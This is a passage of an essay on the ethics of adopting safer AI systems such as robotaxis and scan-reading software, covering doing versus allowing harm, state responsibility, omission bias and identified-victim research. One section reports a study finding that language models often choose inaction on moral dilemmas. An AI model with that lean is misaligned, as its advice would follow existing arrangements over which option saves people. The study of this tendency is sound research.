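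Rulli and Millum use "rescue" for averting a serious harm that is nearly certain, and one person's decision to use an AI system seldom does that. On the Waymo figures used earlier, a woman who takes a robotaxi for ten miles instead of driving avoids about a one in 7.6 million chance of a fatal crash, assuming the robotaxi drives one mile empty for every mile she rides. Her stricter duty not to endanger other people also applies, because she would be the one driving. A large hospital or a national legislature decides for so many people that its choice can be nearly certain to affect whether someone dies. The duty of easy rescue therefore applies more strongly to them than to her.

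### Money, work and control

Suppose robotaxi rides cost a dollar a mile more than driving and a city offers to pay the difference. By the same figures, it would spend about $76 million for each fatal crash it prevented, though it would prevent some injuries too. Paying that much is not an easy rescue, and the city could probably save more people by spending the money on safer crossings. But a city that bans robotaxis can't use this expense as an excuse, because letting people pay for their own rides would cost it very little.

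The calculation can give a different result for a hospital. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, software found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. If such software cost ten dollars a scan, a hospital would pay about $7,100 for each extra cancer found, before counting any savings in radiologists' time. Even if only one in ten of those findings saved a life, it would pay about $71,000 per life saved.

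Lost work counts differently depending on who loses it. A radiologist who expects to lose her job to the tool could say that the duty of easy rescue doesn't require so large a sacrifice. Her profession weakens that excuse, since we wouldn't accept it from a surgeon who hid a pill that made her operations unnecessary. A senator who bans robotaxis to protect taxi drivers would sacrifice nothing himself by allowing them. Rulli and Millum limit an institution's duty to rescue out of fairness to the other people it serves, and the senator can appeal to the same idea. But then he has to show that protecting the drivers' jobs is worth the deaths robotaxis would have prevented, and not just that preventing those deaths would have been a burden.

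People also care about controlling their own choices. Quinn's argument supports a patient who refuses to let an AI read her scan, because she is risking her own life. It gives much less support to someone who insists on driving herself, because her car can kill people who have as much say over their bodies as she has over hers. A doctor who would rather trust her own judgement is in a similar position, since the scan is of someone else's body. A city's control over its streets also has some value, but the people who would be safer with robotaxis should share in that control.

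### Governments that always choose between policies

In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005), the American law professors Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argue that governments cannot rely on the distinction between killing and letting die. They start from a study estimating that each execution in the United States prevents about eighteen murders. Other researchers strongly disputed such findings, and Sunstein and Vermeule do not vouch for them. They argue that if the findings were true, a state without the death penalty would be choosing a policy under which more innocent people die, and it couldn't excuse itself by saying that it had merely failed to prevent murders.

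Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. A government always has some policy about what people may do to one another.
2. Keeping an old policy is therefore as much a choice as adopting a new one.
3. The reasons for excusing individuals who fail to help don't apply to governments.
4. A government therefore can't defend a policy that leads to more deaths by calling it an omission.

To support the first two steps, Sunstein and Vermeule imagine two packages of measures against murder, identical except that one includes executions. Legislators who leave the package without executions in place choose it just as deliberately as if they had written it. They also imagine an absolute monarch who sets all the laws on homicide and then, when her subjects kill each other, claims the same freedom as a private person not to get involved.

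For the third step, they consider why we might excuse individuals for failing to help. People who do harm usually have worse characters than people who fail to help, and a general duty to help would restrict everyone's liberty. It would also be hard for a legal system to assess every failure to help, especially when people were busy helping someone else. These reasons don't work well for an official whom citizens ask to act against domestic violence, because he can't complain that asking him to do his job restricts his liberty.

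Woollard's defence of the distinction between doing and allowing harm helps to show the limits of this argument. In her account, the permission to allow harm protects a person's body and belongings from other people's needs. A government has no body, and it holds its money and powers for the public, so it has little claim to that permission. But the constraint against doing harm protects the victim, whose body is his own whoever threatens it. A government may therefore send its only rescue helicopter to five sailors and leave a sixth to drown, but it may not kill the sixth for organs that would save five patients.

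Sunstein and Vermeule could explain the difference by saying that people would be terrified of a government that took organs. That explanation seems too indirect, because killing the sailor would be wrong even if nobody found out. They could also say that the constraint can be overridden to save enough lives, and they think eighteen lives for one may be enough. But this accepts that there is a constraint to override. Their argument shows that a government needs a better reason for letting people die than a private person does, but not that it needs as strong a reason as it would for killing them.

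The legal scholar Youngjae Lee thinks they attack the wrong distinction. In *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State*, he agrees that a state always acts, but points out that people can also allow harm through their actions, so the state might still only be allowing some deaths. But he doubts this excuses the state, because it has a duty to protect its citizens. He imagines a prison guard who offers to free five children, who may otherwise die in a camp, if a woman called Sophie shoots another prisoner. Perhaps she must refuse if the children are strangers to her, but this is much less clear if they are her own and the prisoner has murdered her husband.

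When a state allows robotaxis, its duty to protect its citizens doesn't conflict with its duty not to kill, except with regard to the people the cars themselves will kill. Kamm's account of letting die also counts against a ban. She thinks letting die can be easier to justify than killing for two reasons: the victim loses only life that he would have had through the agent's help, and saving him would mean imposing on the agent. Neither reason applies to a legislator who votes for a ban. A pedestrian who dies because of the ban loses life that he would have had through Waymo's cars, not through the legislator's help, and allowing the cars imposes nothing on the legislator.

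On Sunstein and Vermeule's premises, a slow approval is also a choice, because an agency that extends its review keeps the existing rule in force. They ask whether regulators may refuse car-safety or drug-safety rules that would save many lives, just because the regulators didn't intend the resulting deaths. An agency that delays a safer system can't rely on that excuse either. But it may learn something during the delay that could prevent a worse mistake, whereas it may learn nothing from a permanent ban.

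### Purposes and intentions

Steiker (2005), in *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required*, replies that a government's special duties don't make the murders it fails to deter equivalent to executions. She objects to extending Sunstein and Vermeule's general premise about governments from civil regulation to criminal justice, not to the premise itself.

One of Steiker's reasons is that an execution is an intentional killing. In an example that Lee quotes, a mother fails to protect her child from a boyfriend, who murders the child. She had a duty to protect the child, so it is no defence that she only failed to act. But which crime she committed depends on her state of mind. Steiker calls it negligent homicide if the mother should have known of the danger, manslaughter if she knew and ignored it, and first-degree murder only if she wanted the child to die.

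Her other reason is that executions are punishments, and a punishment can be unjust in ways other killings are not, for example by being out of proportion to the crime. She argues that Sunstein and Vermeule can't explain why a state shouldn't torture offenders, or punish their innocent relatives, if this deterred enough crime. *Killing in Good Conscience* similarly argues that their logic would justify other injustices by the state.

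Neither reason gives much support to banning robotaxis or approving them slowly. Both policies are civil regulation, and the state can let people use a safer system without killing anyone on purpose. Sunstein and Vermeule's argument is therefore more convincing here than in the debate over capital punishment, for which they wrote it.

But Steiker's scale counts against the word "murder". A legislator who bans robotaxis without looking at the safety figures may be negligent. One who has read them and has no good reason for the ban may be reckless. Steiker would call it second-degree murder if the mother had been practically certain that her child would die, and a national ban could make it practically certain that somebody would die. But a government that builds a large highway can also be practically certain that some workers will die, as Sunstein and Vermeule note, and nobody calls that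 murder if the road is worth building and the sites are reasonably safe.

Lee doubts that purpose settles what the state should do. Burning a Picasso on purpose is worse than losing one through carelessness, but it might still be right to burn one if that would save nineteen others. The philosopher David Enoch goes further in *Intending, Foreseeing, and the State* (2007), arguing that the difference between intending a harm and foreseeing it has no moral importance of its own when a state acts, even if it matters for individuals.

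One difficulty is that a state's intentions are hard to identify, since members of a council can vote the same way for different reasons. Enoch suspects that we often say a state intended something only after deciding that it was responsible for it. If so, we can't use its intention to decide whether it is responsible. He also suggests testing a distinction by imagining someone using it to make a decision. For example, a minister who knows how many people will die under each policy might then ask how many of them she will have killed. Enoch finds such questions somewhat inappropriate for anyone, and especially for a state.

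In *Luck Between Morality, Law, and Justice*, Enoch also assumes that it makes no significant difference whether the state does harm or allows it. Samuel Scheffler has argued that people who hold themselves responsible must give more weight to what they do than to what they merely allow. Enoch thinks this argument is flawed, and that even if it worked for people, it wouldn't work for states, because we don't have to hold states responsible in the same way.

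If Enoch is right, a council member who votes for a ban to protect jobs can't defend herself by saying that she foresaw the deaths but didn't intend them. The same is true of a regulator who takes too long over an approval, or one who approves a dangerous system too soon. But suppose one government delays a medical tool in the regions that voted against the ruling party, hoping its opponents will die, while another delays the tool in similar regions because it can't supply the whole country at once. The same number of people die, yet the first government seems to act much worse. Enoch could say that its officials are worse people and likely to do more harm later, but that leaves out the complaint of the people in those regions that their own government was trying to kill them.

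### Whether the state has authorised the danger

Sunstein and Vermeule say that governments create permissions and prohibitions. For example, a court that refuses to stop a factory's smoke from drifting over somebody's house gives the factory a right to pollute. They are more cautious about murder, saying that a state that punishes it too lightly "does not quite authorize homicide", though they think little depends on the word "authorize".

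This matters more for driving. The state tests and licenses drivers and sets speed limits, so when a careful driver kills someone at a legal speed, the death results from a risk the state has explicitly permitted. It has not permitted drunk driving, but if it bans robotaxis, it forbids a car that could have taken the drunk driver home.

An agency that is slow to approve a tool for reading scans forbids hospitals to use something that might find a tumour, but it doesn't authorise the cancer. If a public hospital is free to buy the tool and doesn't, it neither authorises the cancer nor stops anyone else from using the tool to find it.

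Authorising a risk is not the same as killing the people who die from it. Congress repealed the national speed limits in 1995, and Lee cites an estimate that 12,545 people died over the next ten years as a result. He thinks Sunstein and Vermeule must say that the federal government killed those people, and that even an absurdly low speed limit might be obligatory. The claim about low speed limits doesn't follow, because Sunstein and Vermeule say that rejecting the distinction "only begins the analysis" and that a policy's benefits also count. The claim that the government killed people is harder for them to avoid if they treat every death that results from a policy as a killing by the state. Anyone who says that a city kills people by banning robotaxis should also say that a state kills people by allowing them to drive at 70 miles an hour.

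A state that approves an AI system also authorises its dangers. Suppose a new system will prevent 100 deaths over the next year if it works but cause 300 extra deaths if it has a hidden fault. Another year of tests would reveal any fault. If the chance of a fault is *p*, approving the system now leads to 300*p* avoidable deaths on average, and waiting leads to 100(1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* is 25%, so a regulator that counts all deaths equally should approve the system if *p* is lower. If it gives deaths caused by the system double weight, the threshold falls to about 14%.

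It is hard to see why deaths caused by robotaxis should count twice. Whether the regulator approves the cars or waits, someone is killed by a vehicle that the state has allowed on the road. The case for the extra weight is stronger in medicine, where approval may lead a surgeon to kill a healthy patient in an unnecessary operation, while delay leaves other patients to die of a disease the state did nothing to cause.

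## People killed by the safer system who would otherwise have lived

A regulator who approves driverless cars knows that they will sometimes kill people. Someone who refuses the cars can accept that they are safer, and that more people will die without them, and still defend his refusal. He can argue that he would be letting people die, whereas the regulator would be killing people who would otherwise have lived.

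In a hypothetical city of a million people, human drivers give each resident a 100-in-a-million chance of dying on the road every year. If AI systems did all the driving, the chance would be 20 in a million, and expected deaths would fall from 100 a year to 20. If the crashes under AI are unrelated to those that would have happened under human drivers, each of the 20 victims had only a 100-in-a-million chance of dying anyway. The expected number who would have died either way is 20 × 100/1,000,000, or 0.002. In that case, the change saves about 100 people and kills about 20 others, a net saving of 80 lives.

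Real crashes are not completely independent, since a reckless motorcyclist is in danger whoever drives the other cars. But even if 10,000 motorcyclists suffered half the deaths under both choices, on average only about 0.05 of the 20 victims would have died anyway. Most crashes happen because two people reach the same spot at the same second, and changing the drivers would change the timing of nearly every trip. Each victim's family could therefore say with near certainty that the victim would have lived if the city had kept its human drivers.

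### Lower risk for everyone

Each of those victims was also less likely to die after the change than before it. In *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) consider a choice between killing five people and letting ten die, where chance picks the victims from the same population either way. Everyone is twice as likely to die if you do nothing, so everyone would want you to act. Ritov and Baron argue that if you don't, you hurt them all by going against what they prefer. In the imaginary city, keeping human drivers makes each person five times as likely to die.

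This argument doesn't require anyone to make a sacrifice for other people. When the city decides, a woman who will later die in a crash with an AI car has as much reason as her neighbours to want the change, just as someone later trapped by a seat belt had good reason to want one.

But a policy isn't always justified just because it lowers everyone's risk. In 1975 the philosopher John Harris described a "survival lottery", in which the state kills a healthy person, chosen at random, whenever his organs could save two or more patients. Everyone would be less likely to die young, yet most people think the lottery would be wrong. One difference is that the lottery kills people in order to use their bodies. The deaths of the 20 don't help to save the 100, and the city would prefer that nobody died.

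The difference can't just be that the city doesn't want anyone dead, because the rescue worker who pushes a boulder towards Charlie doesn't want him dead either. But Charlie is already trapped when she pushes it, and he gains nothing from it. When the city changes its drivers, nobody is yet in Charlie's position, and everyone gains some safety.

### Groups, consent and profit

The argument fails if the risk rises for some people. Suppose the AI is bad at recognising wheelchairs, so that the annual risk of death for the city's 10,000 wheelchair users rises from 100 in a million to 1,000 in a million, while everyone else's falls to about 10 in a million. Expected deaths would still fall from 100 a year to about 20, but ten of those would be wheelchair users, and the change would not be in their interest. If the city defended it by pointing to the total, it would be asking them to accept more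 danger for other people's benefit. It would do better to have the fault fixed before adopting the system.

Overall figures can hide an increased risk to a small group. Wheelchair users, for example, are such a small share of pedestrians that their risk could rise without much effect on Waymo's figure for pedestrian injuries.

Many of the people at risk will not have agreed to the change. A pedestrian who has never ridden in a driverless car can still be killed by one. But she never agreed to share the road with human drivers either, so her lack of consent counts against both choices. The lower risk gives her a good reason to agree, but it doesn't mean she has agreed. A hospital can often ask a patient whether an AI may read her scan. A city can't ask every pedestrian, but it can hold a vote or let elected officials decide.

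The company that makes the cars will profit from a product that kills 20 people a year. This isn't wrong in itself, since surgeons are paid for operations that sometimes kill. But suppose the company could halve the deaths with a better sensor and leaves it out to save money. Everyone is still safer than with human drivers, but ten more people die each year than if the company had included the sensor. To justify those ten deaths, the company would have to compare its car with the best one it could reasonably have built, not just with a human driver.

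Vaccines raised similar questions about what a company owes its victims. Ritov and Baron describe the Sabin polio vaccine as safer on the whole than the Salk vaccine, although it occasionally caused polio. Courts held its producer liable for those cases, but nobody had sued the producer of the Salk vaccine over the cases it failed to prevent. In 1986 the US Congress created a scheme, funded by a tax on childhood vaccines, to compensate people injured by them. If the imaginary city paid $5 million to the family of each of the 20 victims, each resident would pay $100 a year. The money would not make up for a death, but the people who gained from the change would at least pay for the compensation.

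### Who should bear the remaining risk

It may also matter who the 20 are. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, the philosopher Kauppinen argues that people who knowingly create a danger should bear more of it than people who happen to be in the way.

In one of Kauppinen's cases, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall into the path of a truck. The driver can't brake in time, but she could swerve onto the footpath, where one man is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks she must not swerve, even though swerving would endanger one person instead of three. In another case, a misleading sign has sent three marathon runners onto a road open to traffic. They could not have known that they were creating a danger, so he thinks the driver may swerve to put fewer people at risk.

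A driverless car would have to tell the students from the runners. Kauppinen doubted that cars in the near future could do this, because doing so requires judging what people knew and intended. He concluded that automating traffic would almost certainly save lives but might not save "the right lives".

Kauppinen applies the same principle to passengers. A man called Jerry looks after his driverless car well, but it malfunctions and veers towards Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. It can either hit her or take Jerry into a ravine. Neither is to blame, but only Jerry chose to do something he knew could endanger others. A human driver in Jerry's place might be allowed to save himself. But the car's programmer is not in danger, so Kauppinen thinks she should direct more of the risk towards Jerry by default. Because Jerry is only slightly responsible, she might program the car to choose the ravine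 four times out of five.

Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin argue that someone like Jerry has done only what other users of driverless cars do, and is simply unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck can free Jerry from blame without making it fair for Janey to bear the harm from his trip.

His default could lead to more deaths if it discouraged people from using the cars. If a tenth of the imaginary city's travel went back to human drivers, expected deaths would rise from 20 to about 28 (a tenth of 100 plus nine-tenths of 20), and some of the extra victims would be people like Janey.

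Kauppinen's principle also gives little support to refusing a much safer car. Even if all 20 people it killed were pedestrians and cyclists, fewer pedestrians and cyclists would die than before if they had made up more than 20 of the original 100 deaths. In the United States they make up roughly a fifth of road deaths, so even in this worst case they would be about as safe as before.

Rather than call for a ban, Kauppinen suggests that human drivers might take over where cars are likely to hit people. He accepts that this would probably lead to more accidents. The suggestion looks worse now than when he made it because, given Waymo's record with pedestrians, returning to human drivers on crowded streets would probably hurt many more innocent people than it protected.

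### Experiments on action and inaction

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from action as worse than equal or greater harm from inaction. Psychologists have often studied it with vaccines, which, like a safer AI system, can kill people who would otherwise have lived.

In Ritov and Baron's first experiment, 53 students considered a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children and a vaccine that prevents it completely but kills some children through side effects. They gave the highest vaccine death rate that a government should accept in a compulsory programme. Anyone concerned only with the number of deaths would accept 9 in 10,000. When the vaccine might kill children who would not have died of the disease, only 9% of the students accepted a rate that high, and 23% would accept no deaths. When the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the disease anyway, 47% accepted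 9 in 10,000. The totals were the same in both versions, so many of the students evidently cared whether the victims would otherwise have lived.

A vaccine that killed 2 children in 10,000 would cut deaths to a fifth, as the cars do in the imaginary city. In Ritov and Baron's second experiment, participants would on average vaccinate their own child if the vaccine killed up to about 5.5 in 10,000, and would support a compulsory programme at up to about 5.8. The average participant would therefore accept a vaccine that reduced deaths by the same proportion as the city's cars.

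In one variation of the second experiment, participants accepted more deaths when the vaccine failed to protect children, about 7.1 in 10,000, than when its side effects killed them. By the same logic, people might forgive a robotaxi more easily for failing to avoid a speeding driver than for driving into a road worker. In another variation, participants accepted fewer deaths, about 4.4 in 10,000, when they learned that only 100 children in every 10,000 were vulnerable to the vaccine and that no test could find them. Ritov and Baron call this hesitation irrational, because each child's risk is unchanged and nobody can get the missing information. But a car company can often find out whom its software detects badly, so waiting for that information can make sense.

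In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) asked 57 students about John, a tennis player who hopes his opponent will fall ill from eating a salad dressing. In one version John recommends the dressing, and in another he says nothing when his opponent orders it. The students knew that John wanted the same result in both, but 65% rated staying silent as less immoral than recommending the dressing.

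Far fewer people chose inaction when it was the more dangerous option. In another experiment, 48 participants compared an infection that had a 20% chance of causing brain damage with a treatment that had a 15% chance. They preferred doing nothing in 13% of comparisons. When the researchers swapped the percentages, participants preferred the riskier treatment in 2%. In a third experiment, only 2 of 32 participants thought that diverting a runaway train from a track with three men to a track with two was worse than leaving it on its course.

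These early studies used small groups of students, who compared the action and the inaction side by side. In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) registered their plan in advance and repeated the experiment about John with 313 Americans, each of whom read only one version. Those who read about the action still rated John's behavior as more immoral than those who read about his silence did, by a little under half a standard deviation. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, a random person from the first group would judge John more harshly than a random person from the second about 62% of the time.

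*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) combined 49 results from 21 samples and found an average effect of about the same size, 0.45 standard deviations. The true average could plausibly be from 0.14 to 0.77, and some tests suggested that researchers had left weaker results unpublished. The effect was stronger when people judged morality and blame than when they made decisions. So the evidence that people blame a regulator more for deaths she causes than for deaths she allows is better than the evidence that they would choose a policy under which more people die.

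Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb have criticised the vaccine studies. According to Jamison and colleagues, Connolly and Reb think it would be more accurate to ask people whether they would vaccinate than to have them work through a range of probabilities. They also point out that some people may reject any option that carries a risk of death, without comparing it with the alternative. For *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues surveyed 200 magazine subscribers about their real decisions on vaccinating their children against whooping cough. Jamison and colleagues say this survey extended the laboratory findings to real choices. But the magazine had published articles for and against the vaccine, so its readers may have been unusually divided about it.

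It's unclear whether officials would be more or less prone to this bias than other people. Scientific American describes an online study in which 2,400 participants chose between a vaccine with a 5% chance of killing and a flu with a 10% chance. Those who played a parent, a doctor or a medical director chose the vaccine more often than those deciding for themselves. But in Spranca and colleagues' experiment, participants who played a public health official favoured inaction at least as much as those who played a patient.

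People may also resist driverless cars simply because they are new. In *Status-quo and omission biases*, Ritov and Baron separated dislike of change from a preference for inaction by using scenarios in which things would change unless someone acted. Participants still preferred inaction. If this applies to robotaxis, people should be more reluctant to let them into a city than to let them stay there.

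### Harm by automated cars

In *Machines versus humans* (2019), Peng Liu, Yong Du and Zhigang Xu gave people written descriptions of crashes. Participants thought a crash was more serious if it involved a self-driving car than if it involved a human-driven one, even when the injuries were the same and another vehicle was at fault.

Edmond Awad and colleagues found a different pattern in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated counterparts when both make mistakes*, from 2020. They described cases in which a car killed a pedestrian while a person and a machine shared control. If only one had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. If both had made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would.

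Both results can be right, because people may be more alarmed by a crash involving a machine and still look for a human to blame. But a robotaxi has no human driver, so the second study doesn't show that people would be lenient towards the company that runs it.

### Whether the preference for inaction is a mistake

Spranca and colleagues think it is a mistake to judge John more harshly for causing harm than for letting it happen, because he wants the same thing in both versions, knows the same facts and makes hardly any more effort in one than in the other. People normally have good reasons to judge harmful actions more harshly, since these tend to involve more malice, and someone who fails to help often doesn't know about the danger. Spranca and colleagues think people keep applying this rule of thumb when those reasons are absent, like a student who uses the formula for a parallelogram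 to find the area of a trapezium. They also suspect self-interest, because people who hold themselves responsible only for what they do needn't worry about everyone they could have helped.

But an experiment can't show that 65% of students were wrong about John unless doing harm is no worse than allowing it. Spranca and colleagues take that claim from Jonathan Bennett and from utilitarians, and they set aside intuitions against it because the bias may have produced them. Quinn and Woollard defend the distinction between doing and allowing harm by arguing from people's say over their own bodies, not just from intuitions about cases. If they are right, many of the students were responding to a real moral difference.

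It is much harder to defend a patient who chooses a 20% chance of brain damage for herself over a 15% chance. Nobody else's rights are at stake, and she gains nothing by accepting the higher risk. The same is true of a parent who refuses a vaccine that would make her own child safer. She may fear regretting the vaccination if the child died, but Ritov and Baron point out that the regret would be hers, not the child's.

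A compulsory programme is different because the state forces parents to accept a vaccine that will kill some children and save others. One of Ritov and Baron's participants objected to this, and people can object to compulsion without being biased towards inaction. Ritov and Baron also found, in *Protected values and omission bias*, that people who think certain things should never be traded off show more omission bias. Some of the participants who accepted no deaths from the vaccine may therefore have been following a rule against killing children rather than misjudging the numbers. But a rule against allowing anything on the road that will kill people would also rule out human drivers.

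If one parent can reasonably choose the lower risk for her child, it is hard to see why thousands of parents would be wrong to do the same, even though some children will then die who would otherwise have lived. Much the same reasoning applies to a city that lowers the risk for every resident. Contractualists, who ask whether each person could reasonably object, disagree about whether to judge the city by those risks or by the deaths that follow.

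Someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die can still compare the number of people killed with the number saved. In the imaginary city, the 20 deaths would outweigh the 100 only if each counted more than five times as much. That would be a very large difference, especially since human drivers would otherwise kill many of the 100. If the AI cars instead killed 90 people and saved 100 others, giving slightly more weight to killing would be enough to justify refusing them.

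People might also choose inaction to avoid blame. DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011) propose in *The Omission Strategy* that how people judge others' actions and omissions can explain people's own choices. An official who approves the cars can expect to hear from the families of the 20 people killed, but the 100 people saved won't know to thank her. Refusing may be safest for her career, but that doesn't justify her decision to the people who die because of it.

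### The lean toward inaction in language models

Officials and doctors may ask a language model for advice on such choices, or let it decide. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested models on 218 moral dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, you have hit a deer with your car and it is in pain. In the first version, a friend will kill it to end its pain if you ask him to. In the second, he will kill it unless you stop him. A model that answers "no" both times leaves the deer suffering in the first version and lets it die in the second.

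Across eight models, the share of dilemmas in which the model chose inaction both times ranged from 6% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for its much smaller Gemma 3 12B. In all three families where researchers compared two sizes, the larger model did this less often. Among five more models, the share ranged from 6% for GPT-4o to 25% for GLM-4.6, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 18%. Companies have since released stronger models, which may behave differently.

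The researchers had picked dilemmas likely to reveal the tendency. On average, the eight models chose inaction both times in 30% of these dilemmas, but in only about 17% of a random selection. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the 30% to 14%, but raised the share in which they chose to act both times from 6% to 14%, so some models had only replaced a tendency toward inaction with one toward action. Lee and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, which found a stronger lean toward inaction in models than in people, but used only 13 pairs of dilemmas.

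You might reasonably answer "no" both times, refusing to order the deer's death and also refusing to interfere with your friend, and Lee and colleagues don't claim that acting is morally better. But if a model advises a hospital not to install a safer tool for reading scans, and would also advise it not to cancel an installation already under way, its advice depends on what the hospital has already arranged rather than on which choice would save more patients.

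## How people respond to identified and statistical victims

People might neglect the deaths that a safer AI system would prevent because they prefer inaction, and also because nobody knows who the victims would be. In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a six-year-old girl with brown hair who needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas. He wrote that strangers would send a flood of small donations to save her. But if Massachusetts hospitals would get worse without a sales tax, and slightly more patients would die as a result, he thought few people would be upset or offer money.

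This tendency to give more help to an identified victim is called the identified-victim effect. It might explain why one person killed by a driverless car gets more attention than the people such cars would have saved. But experiments have found a much weaker effect than Schelling's example suggests, and hardly any involved victims like those who die because people refuse a safer AI system.

### What Schelling's example runs together

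The girl differs from the hospital patients in several ways. She is one person, and people know something about her. She will certainly die sooner without the operation, whereas the number of extra hospital deaths is a guess. She is also the whole group at risk, so the operation would help everyone in that group, while the tax would save a tiny share of the state's patients.

Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*, tried to test these differences separately. They gave 86 people pairs of scenarios that differed in one main respect and asked them to rate how important it was to act in each. The table shows how many people rated each scenario higher.

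| Difference tested | Scenario A | Scenario B | A higher | B higher | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal details | An injured young secretary on her way to see her parents | An injured "person" | 8 | 13 | 64 |
| Certainty | Ten people who will die from contaminated yogurt | About ten who will probably die from an allergy to yogurt | 26 | 6 | 54 |
| Share of the group saved | All 25 people killed each year at one interchange | 25 of the 50,000 killed each year on American roads | 44 | 13 | 29 |
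| Timing | Someone already exposed to a deadly pesticide | Someone about to be exposed | 12 | 24 | 50 |

The share of the at-risk group that was saved mattered most. When another 41 people compared the scenarios side by side, they still preferred saving 25 out of 25 to saving 25 out of 50,000, by 21 to 3. They preferred preventing certain deaths by only 11 to 8. Jenni and Loewenstein acknowledge that a programme ending all the deaths at one interchange might also sound more effective or cheaper.

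In a second study, they questioned 121 adults at Pittsburgh's airport. Some read about "a man" or "a woman" trapped in a collapsed car park after an earthquake. Others read about a named victim, such as Bob Wright, a 42-year-old teacher and basketball coach with a wife and a small son, and some of them also saw a photograph. Neither the details nor the photograph made people more willing to close a busy motorway to protect the victim. People gave higher priority to saving two pedestrians a year when there were four deaths at an intersection than when there were 1,700 in Pennsylvania, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

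The airport visitors also imagined running a hospital with a tight budget. In one version, they refuse an experimental treatment that has a 0.1% chance of saving a child with lead poisoning. In the other, they refuse a screening programme when there is a 0.1% chance that any child in the area will be exposed to fatal levels of lead. In both versions, a child then dies. People felt more responsible for the child who was already in hospital, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. A hospital that refuses an AI tool for reading scans is usually more like the one that refuses screening, because it doesn't yet know which patients the tool would help.

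### Victims who have been chosen but not named

A victim can count as identified even if nobody knows their name. In *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims*, the philosopher Norman Daniels (2012) contrasts a passenger lying injured in a wrecked car on a particular corner with someone who, based on traffic records, is expected to be in a similar crash tomorrow. Only the passenger is identified today, although the other person may be identified by tomorrow night.

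Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, tested whether people give more to a victim who has already been selected, even when they don't know who it is. They gave students $10 each and then took the money back from half of them by lot. Each student who kept the money could share it with one who had lost it. Some drew their partner's number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it afterwards. Neither group learned who the partner was, but those who drew first gave $3.42 on average, while the others gave $2.12.

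The same researchers then approached 234 people in public places around Pittsburgh, paid them $5 for a survey and showed them a letter from the housing charity Habitat for Humanity. The letter described four families and said the charity either had already chosen one to get a house or would choose one later. Neither version said which family would get it. People gave $2.93 on average if the charity had already chosen and $2.33 if it hadn't.

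These experiments isolate the effect of identification better than Schelling's example, because participants learned nothing about the victim that might have increased their sympathy. But both experiments were fairly small, and if identification had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one in the charity experiment would still occur by chance about one time in twenty.

### Donations and later replications

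The best-known experiment is in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007). The researchers paid people $5 for answering a questionnaire and invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. People who read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. People who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43. People who were told about the identified-victim effect beforehand gave less to Rokia but no more to the statistical victims.

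This experiment shows that a charity may raise more money with one child's story than with statistics, but it doesn't show why. Donors may have given more because Rokia had a name and a face, because she was one person, or because they could imagine solving her whole problem, whereas $5 would make no visible difference to millions of people.

Later researchers have found a much smaller effect. In 2016 Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying victims and helping them. If donations are normally distributed, someone who reads about an identified victim would give more than someone who reads about an unidentified one about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if identification made no difference. The effect was almost zero in the three largest studies, one of which had 12,802 participants.

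Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman reanalysed those results in 2023. They found signs that weaker results had gone unpublished, and when they allowed for this, the average correlation fell to 0.002. They also repeated parts of the 2007 experiment and found no effect. By their estimate, identifying the victim explained at most about 0.3% of the variation in what people would give. *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists theirs as the only attempt and records it as failed. But participants in the replication only imagined donating, while the original participants gave real money.

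Another team tested whether people respond most strongly to a single victim with a name and a picture, as Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov had reported in 2005. In the new experiment, 1,835 Americans read about either one sick child or eight. They said they would give about $3 on average in either case. Names and pictures made no clear difference, except that people offered slightly less to children with Russian names. Participants could offer no more than $5, so the experiment may have missed some differences.

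These results give little reason to think that a name or a photograph has a large effect by itself. A story about one person can still move people. Strangers gave over $700,000 to Jessica McClure, a toddler who spent 58 hours in a Texas well in 1987. But their donations may also reflect her age, the dramatic rescue on national television, and the knowledge that her life depended on it.

The share of victims saved has a larger and more consistent effect. Erlandsson (2021), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested in separate evaluation*, ran ten studies with 9,187 participants in total. In one, people rated a medical project out of 100. Its average score was 79 when it could treat six of six patients, 73 when it could treat four of four, and 44 when it could treat six of 100. But when people had to choose between treating four of four patients and six of 100, just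 under half chose the four.

Erlandsson also found that people did not prefer saving fewer identified patients over more statistical ones, but did prefer saving fewer patients now over more later. That preference could make people less willing to accept a safer system whose benefits take years to arrive.

The same number of lives can therefore seem important or trivial depending on the comparison. On the most favourable assumptions used earlier, Waymo's fleet prevents about 3.5 fatal crashes a year. That seems like almost nothing in a country with more than 36,000 road deaths a year, but the company's claim of 95% fewer serious crashes sounds like nearly solving the problem. Someone deciding whether to allow the cars needs to know the number of lives saved rather than either proportion.

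### Elaine Herzberg and the people a car would have saved

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The police released video from the car, and newspapers around the world printed her name.

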